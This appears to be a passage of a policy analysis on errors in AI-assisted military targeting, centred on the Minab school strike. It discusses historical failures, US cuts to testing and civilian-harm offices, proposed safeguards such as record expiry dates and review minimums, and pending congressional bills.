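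Civilian harm also goes unrecorded if nobody looks for it. According to Air Force Times, Politico reported in early 2026 that the Pentagon had cut the staff of its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one. Suppose ten investigators can examine 200 reports a year and confirm 60. One investigator working at the same speed would examine 20 and confirm 6. Recorded incidents would fall by 90 per cent even if the strikes had not changed, and somebody might wrongly credit the new software with the fall.

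### Tests in favourable conditions

Patriot's designers built it to shoot down aircraft and to move often, so they did not expect a battery to run for days without a restart. Its computer counted time in tenths of a second and stored one-tenth slightly too low, by about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths, its clock was off by about a third of a second, in which a Scud travels more than 500 metres. On 25 February 1991, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for over 100 hours when a Scud approached. The battery searched the wrong part of the sky and did not fire. The missile killed 28 American soldiers the day before corrected software arrived.

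A short test would have missed this fault, just as testing a model only in the desert would miss its weakness in snow. The foreword to Nalty's history warns that a technology that "succeeded brilliantly in tests may fail in actual combat", and adds that what fails on one battlefield may succeed on another years later. Igloo White's sensors, for example, were very effective in early 1968 at Khe Sanh, a besieged American base, where even the Marines who had opposed the project said so. There, the sensors covered the approaches to a single base instead of a road network that the enemy kept extending.

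Tests are more informative when somebody tries to make the system fail. Crootof describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which eight Marines had to get past a system trained to recognise Marines. Some turned somersaults, some hid under a cardboard box and one posed as a fir tree. The system detected none of them. If the Marines had walked normally, the system would have scored much better, but the agency would have learned much less about how it would perform against a real enemy.

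### A smaller test office and a faster strategy

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The office oversees realistic tests of major systems and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. In a memo of 28 May 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and ended its use of contractors.

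The memo justified the cut by citing an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential work, which it said slowed the delivery of weapons. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. The services still run their own tests, but fewer outsiders are left to examine how those tests were designed and what their results mean, which is the part of the work that the Patriot case shows to be weak. Nobody can yet tell how many faults the office will miss as a result.

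Hegseth's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which uses the administration's new name for the Defense Department, followed on 9 January 2026. It calls for an "AI-first" force and treats speed as decisive. It directs the department to make new commercial models available within 30 days of their public release. It lists testing and certification among the obstacles to remove, and sets up a board that can waive requirements not fixed by law. Hegseth accepts that some systems will be imperfect but considers moving too slowly the greater risk.

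That judgement could be correct for some uses. If a tool that summarises supply reports makes a mistake, someone can usually fix it, while a two-year delay is certain to do some harm. For a tool that helps choose targets, weighing mistakes against delay requires an estimate of how often the tool is wrong, and the strategy weakens the process that would produce that estimate. Release dates and user numbers are also much easier to report than errors, so a department that manages by speed will tend to hear good news before bad.

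### Blaming AI before the facts are known

Critics can also overestimate a technology's importance. After the Minab strike, many people suspected AI before any evidence connected it to the choice of the school. Crootof argues that blaming the technology would be a mistake even if AI had played a part, because the Pentagon designed the process in which people used it. A ban on Claude, for example, would have left the old record of the school in the database.

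Others said just as early that AI was not to blame. Within weeks of the strike, Ihor Matviyuk, the head of a Ukrainian drone company who had no inside knowledge of the case, told Air Force Times that the main problem was the school's closeness to a military site. He was right to suspect old data, but the Pentagon's investigators later reportedly found that over-reliance on AI was also a cause.

Writers can also attribute old accidents to new causes. Crootof presents the Vincennes disaster of 1988 as a case of automation bias, in which the ship's Aegis system labelled an airliner as a fighter and the crew deferred to it. But Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write in their 2024 study that Aegis worked correctly, and the Navy's own investigation found no malfunction. A navy that relied only on Crootof's account might train crews to distrust a display that was right.

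### When ordinary software becomes AI

A vague label makes both kinds of exaggeration easier. Wood and colleagues write that people now apply the term "AI" to virtually any system that uses an algorithm or automates a complex task. Even a standard textbook definition of AI, the study of agents that "do the right thing", would arguably include a toaster. Wood and colleagues prefer a definition that requires a system to learn from data and improve its own behaviour. They also complain that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutinising it.

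By that standard, Igloo White's computers were not AI. They looked up which sensor had gone off and where it was, and people did much of the rest. Some of Maven's functions work much the same way. If a seller calls the whole platform AI, buyers credit the less reliable image models with the reliability of the database queries. If a critic does the same, he ends up blaming machine learning for a mistake in an ordinary record. An officer who hears that "the AI" has checked a target cannot tell from that whether a model examined recent images or a query found an entry that somebody typed in ten years ago.

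## Which safeguards catch these errors?

An officer who hears that someone has checked a target needs to know what the check covered. A review date can expose an old record but not a misread video, and a list of hospitals doesn't protect a family in a private house. Armed forces therefore need several safeguards, but most of these require the same analysts in the same few hours before a strike. Much of the evidence for these safeguards comes from strikes where they were missing or failed, which is weaker evidence than testing them in a trial would provide.

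### Expiry dates for target records

The simplest protection against a stale record is an expiry date, after which the software keeps the site off strike lists until an analyst has reviewed it. If the imagery for the Minab school was seven years old, almost any such rule would have kept the school off the list. A similar rule for the no-strike list might have revealed that its address for the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was three years out of date, but it would not have corrected the faulty method that led the planners to the wrong building.

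The number of analysts needed depends on how often they review each record. In an invented example, a command keeps 50,000 records, and 3 per cent of the sites change use each year. A review takes an hour, and each analyst has 1,600 hours a year for reviews.

| Time between reviews | Share of records stale on average | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 14% | 3 |
| 2 years | 3% | 16 |
| 6 months | 0.8% | 63 |

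These figures assume that reviewers notice every change. At Minab, several people reviewed the building and left the entry unchanged. An analyst who confirms only that the roof is still there resets the date without learning how the building is used, so the rule has to require new evidence of that use.

Requiring a re-check just before an attack takes less staff time than regularly reviewing the whole database, because it covers only the targets that commanders have chosen. At an hour per target, re-checking 1,000 targets takes 1,000 hours, while reviewing the whole database every two years takes 25,000 hours a year. But the re-checks come when staff are busiest. Software could enforce them by blocking a target's release until someone attaches a recent image.

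### No-strike lists from outside sources

Aid groups can report where their clinics are, and Médecins Sans Frontières had given the US military the correct coordinates of its hospital in Kunduz before the US airstrike there. Online maps and business listings can identify places that nobody has reported, probably including the Minab school.

Outside information is most useful when it is independent of the target database. In Belgrade, both official records had the same old embassy address, so their agreement did not confirm that it was correct. Even an accurate no-strike list fails if the aircraft takes off without it, as happened at Kunduz, and no list covers every private home. Lists also do little to protect people on the move. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* discusses an April 2024 case in which Israeli forces struck a visibly marked convoy of the aid group World Central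 Kitchen.

Open sources also contain errors. A map may place a school two streets away or show a clinic that has closed, and an enemy could add a fake one. If a target matches a protected site in these sources, the strike should therefore pause until a person has checked the match. Suppose a search flags 150 of 1,000 targets, and 3 of those 150 are protected sites. At 20 minutes each, checking the flagged targets would take 50 hours, or about one shift for six analysts. A command could test the search in peacetime by running it on an old target list with known mistakes.

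### A team that argues the site is civilian

After the 2021 Kabul strike, the Air Force's inspector general recommended having a team challenge the main interpretation. Such a team can help catch misread evidence by asking how an aid worker's day would look on the same video, and which details don't fit that explanation. It can't supply evidence that nobody collected, and if it starts from the same database entry as everyone else, it will probably accept any mistake in that entry. It also needs skilled analysts, whom other teams will want.

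Teams assigned to challenge the prevailing view have a discouraging record. Israel's department for this purpose did not prevent the surprise of October 2023. Informal dissent also failed in Uruzgan, where the drone crew resisted reports of children, and before the Belgrade bombing, when an officer who doubted the target reached only colleagues at his own level. Such a team probably needs a direct line to the commander or the power to delay a strike.

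A command could test its review team by mixing files on known civilian sites into the queue. If the team receives 20 of these and objects to 15, it catches about three-quarters of errors of that kind. Airports similarly test their screeners by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of bags. The planted files would also keep reviewers alert when the software is nearly always right. The command would need a reliable way to remove them before anyone attacked the sites.

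### Minimum review times and caps on volume

The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional human rights commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Army Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). A minimum review time would rule out the 20-second approvals that officers described in Gaza. Tying the number of targets to the number of reviewers would also limit rushed approvals, because a commander who wanted more targets would have to find more reviewers or wait.

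Some real targets will escape during the delay, so a fixed minimum review time suits buildings better than missile launchers that are about to move. Extra time also doesn't help much if the reviewer has no further evidence to examine, as in the robot experiment.

Staff can also get around a cap by counting a whole compound as one target. The Minab attack hit the school and at least six buildings in the neighbouring base. If planners had put all seven in one file, an hour's review, split evenly, would have left less than nine minutes for the school.

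Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six bills that US senators introduced in May and June. Nearly all require some form of human control, but they do not specify how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs.

### Showing the age and source of the evidence

A targeting screen could show, beside each claim, when someone last confirmed it and where it came from. For the invented warehouse, an officer would see that the label "radar workshop" came from a three-year-old entry, and that the score, the rank and the written summary all relied on it. A similar display would have shown American analysts that Curveball was the source of almost all the reports on mobile laboratories. Such a display needs few extra staff once the records contain the dates and sources, but filling the gaps in old records could take years.

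The ICRC warns that a system that merges several analyses into one output can leave its user to decide only whether to trust the system. Separating the sources again lets the user question specific ones, but this won't reveal that a source is lying or that everybody has misread a recent image.

Detailed explanations can make wrong advice more persuasive, so more information on the screen does not guarantee a better decision. If CNN's account of Minab is right, commanders saw warnings that their intelligence was old and went ahead. Such warnings are easy to ignore when hundreds of targets carry them, but they would be harder to ignore if each one blocked the strike until a named officer gave a reason for continuing.

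### Tests with civilians and protected emblems

Field tests can catch a model's own mistakes before a war if the test conditions resemble those of the war. *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* points out that the Pentagon does not specifically require targeting software to recognise aid workers or the red cross, red crescent and red crystal, the emblems protected by the Geneva Conventions. Aid convoys can look military to a model because they travel in columns, use armoured vehicles and stay in contact with armed groups to arrange safe passage. Just Security proposes pass/fail tests that the software would fail if it recommended a strike when an emblem was present. Commanders would also have to certify that a system suits the aid groups and civilian conditions in their region.

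Passing a small number of tests is weak evidence that a model is reliable. If a model passes all 30 tests it is given, its true failure rate could still be almost 10 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 tests without a failure, and the result applies only to conditions like those in the tests.

Testing also cannot remove some limits of emblem recognition. Enemies can misuse emblems, aid groups use many different logos, and an ordinary school usually carries no protected emblem. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* adds that Israeli forces have killed medics and journalists whose vehicles and clothing were clearly marked. Some reports call those attacks deliberate. If they were, better recognition would not have prevented them.

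Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would require software used in decisions on force to make errors no more often than trained human operators. The comparison is sensible, but the Maven team had trouble making it because they had no human baseline. The standard also doesn't limit the total number of errors, so a model could meet it and still cause more mistakes than human operators by nominating more targets.

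### Logs and published inquiries

A log or an inquiry can show which check failed, though too late to help the people in the building. A useful log would record which version of a model produced an output, which database entry it used, what the officer saw and how long the review lasted. Without these details, investigators may be unable to tell whether software contributed to the error. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the same commission that the military has limited ability to work out whether AI contributes to wrongful targeting of civilians.

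Keeping logs takes little staff time, but reading them takes more, and that time is probably best spent on near misses. If reviewers stop nine of every ten wrong nominations, there are nine near misses for each wrong strike, and investigators can study them before anyone dies. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Senate proposal to create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

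Some evidence suggests that public inquiries lead to reforms. The Belgrade investigation led to a proposal that target folders state how an analyst located a building, and after the intelligence failure over Iraq, the Defense Intelligence Agency began attaching warnings to a fabricator's old reports. But these remedies address the mistake that prompted them, and they depend on the findings reaching people who could use them. The Pentagon has withheld its report on Minab, so other countries that store targets in similar databases cannot yet learn from it.

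### The American civilian-harm programme

The United States tried to combine several of these safeguards after the Kabul strike and the New York Times review of confidential Pentagon assessments. In 2022 the Defense Department adopted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. Its eleven objectives included training against cognitive biases and a review of imagery analysts' technical training, according to the Arab Reform Initiative. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence was to be a hub for analysis and training. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) credits American forces with improvements in recent years, such as using several intelligence sources and teams that advised on where civilians were.

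The second Trump administration then sought to close the centre, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* explains that only Congress can abolish it, because federal law requires the Pentagon to operate it. The Pentagon instead reportedly cut the centre's staff by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. In May 2026 the department's inspector general found that programme staff had been lost or reassigned. Funding for the programme's civilian-harm data platform had ended, and its senior steering committee had stopped meeting.

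David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, doubts that the approach would suit a war with a country like China, because it would be much larger and faster than a counter-insurgency. The action plan claims to apply to both kinds of war. Deptula's objection is strong for targets that appear during fighting, when a team of advisers can't study every vehicle, but weaker for buildings that have been in a database for decades, since staff can check those before a war starts.

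No published study shows how many deaths the programme prevented, and the cuts began less than three years after its launch. No one can show that a full team would have noticed the Minab school either. But checking for civilian use was the team's job, and none of its members reviewed the site. Central Command says it is still working on the problem. In October 2026 it held a symposium with technical experts and foreign allies on reducing civilian harm, The Straits Times reported.

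### What has Congress required?

Apart from the law on the centre, Congress has set few specific rules for targeting software. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the defence policy act for fiscal 2026 includes work on a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon already uses. The Senate bills of 2026 would go further.

| Sponsors | Requirement that bears on targeting errors |
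|---|---|
| Slotkin | Error rates no higher than those of trained operators |
| Schiff | Tests in realistic conditions with civilians present; operators assess whether an output is lawful |
| Gillibrand | Extra human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs |
| Coons and Reed | Categories of AI according to how much human judgement each needs |
| Kelly | Training and design that help commanders and operators understand the situation |
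| Kelly and Cotton | A study of how AI affects the skills and performance of military staff |

Gillibrand's requirement would catch errors when the model's confidence score is low, but not when it is high. None of the requirements in the table sets a maximum age for a target record, though the age of the record was the main weakness at Minab.

Some of these ideas entered the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version in June, 18 to 9. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that a clause by Senator Mark Kelly would write Directive 3000.09 into law. This Pentagon policy requires human judgement in the use of autonomous weapons, so it does not clearly cover software that only advises. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House proposal would close this gap by extending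 the rules to systems used for planning, developing targets, choosing weapons or recommending attacks.

Other clauses are meant to make the Pentagon hand over its investigations. The Senate committee would withhold 75 per cent of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel money until it received the investigations of Minab and of three strikes in Yemen in 2025, according to Military Times' *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (2026). This would put more pressure on the Pentagon than the House clause, whose 30-day deadline starts only when the Pentagon declares its report complete. But both clauses would send the report to Congress, which would not have to make all of it public.

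The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Most Democrats opposed it because of the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version a week earlier for the same reason (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). In November's midterm elections, Democrats won control of both chambers from January, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain. Negotiators were still working on the final text on 28 November, and none of these provisions had become law by then (Huber, 2026, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?*).

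### Can AI catch the errors?

Since the Minab strike, Palantir has developed a tool in Maven for re-examining the intelligence behind a target. Public accounts don't explain what the tool compares or report any test of it. A query that looks for old review dates would find different errors from a model that compares satellite images or a language model that rereads the target folder.

Comparing old and new images would suit a case like Minab, where the changes were visible from above. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sites have become civilian, and software flags 300 sites with visible changes, including 15 of those 20. At 15 minutes each, analysts would need 75 hours to review the flagged sites. They would find the 15 if they interpreted the changes correctly, but would miss the other five, whose use had changed only indoors.

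Software can also look for civilians directly. Just Security suggests judging targeting tools partly by how well they detect civilians and recognise patterns of civilian life. There is little public evidence that this works beyond one case, in which Maven's software found a shepherd in an old video. An officer may take the lack of a warning to mean that no civilians are present, so the screen should show what the software examined, for instance "12 minutes of video, all before dawn".

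A second model helps only if it can be right where the first is wrong. Suppose the first model finds 16 of 20 stale records. If the second is equally good, uses fresh images, and has misses unrelated to the first's, it should find about three of the remaining four. If it uses the same database, its input will include the same "military facility" label that caused the first model's misses. It may then find none of the four, and its agreement with the first model would add almost no evidence that the records are current.

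Buying a second model from another company does not solve the problem if both models read the same old database entry. Applying one company's model to the entry and then to a new photograph gives a more independent check. The ICRC recommends designing systems so that users can cross-check an output against another source of information. To check what a building is used for, that source might be a teacher's website, an aid group's list or a person who knows the street.

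AI checks are safest when they can stop a strike but cannot approve one. A false warning then causes a delay, and if the software misses an error, the officer is no worse off than without it, as long as the human checks continue. If commanders shorten those checks because the software seems to be doing the checking, it can lead to more mistakes overall, even if it catches some.

### New rules or existing law?

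The ICRC accepts that decision-support systems may help commanders consider more of the available information, and it does not ask states to give them up. It holds that people must make the legal judgements and be able to understand and challenge the software's output. It argues that relying on one output alone to decide that an object is a military objective is unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess information from all available sources.

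In March 2026, Human Rights Watch said that targeting decisions should not rest solely on AI recommendations. By June, its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for such decisions until states have met conditions such as reliable data and meaningful human control. What counts as a feasible precaution depends on the circumstances, but in its view an army that chooses a faster method cannot then use lack of time as an excuse for not checking.

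A moratorium would stop the use of systems that score people and prevent the errors they introduce. It would leave old records in place, and it might also remove tools that could find them, depending on what counts as a "basis" for a decision. For example, an officer who rejects a target because software detected a playground is using AI to make a targeting decision, though there seems to be little reason to forbid this.

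Governments have mostly preferred non-binding commitments, such as the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Human Rights Watch finds the language of these commitments too abstract. In UN talks on autonomous weapons, the United States has long opposed a new treaty and argued that the existing law of war is sufficient. The same argument applies to decision-support systems, because distinction, proportionality and precautions bind a commander whatever tools the staff use, and states must already review new weapons.

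Minab gives this view some support, since existing law already forbids an attack on a school and Human Rights Watch itself considers the strike a violation of that law. But the existing rules set no maximum age for a target record, no minimum length for a review and no required contents for a log. An army could set all three in its own regulations without waiting for a treaty or for Congress.
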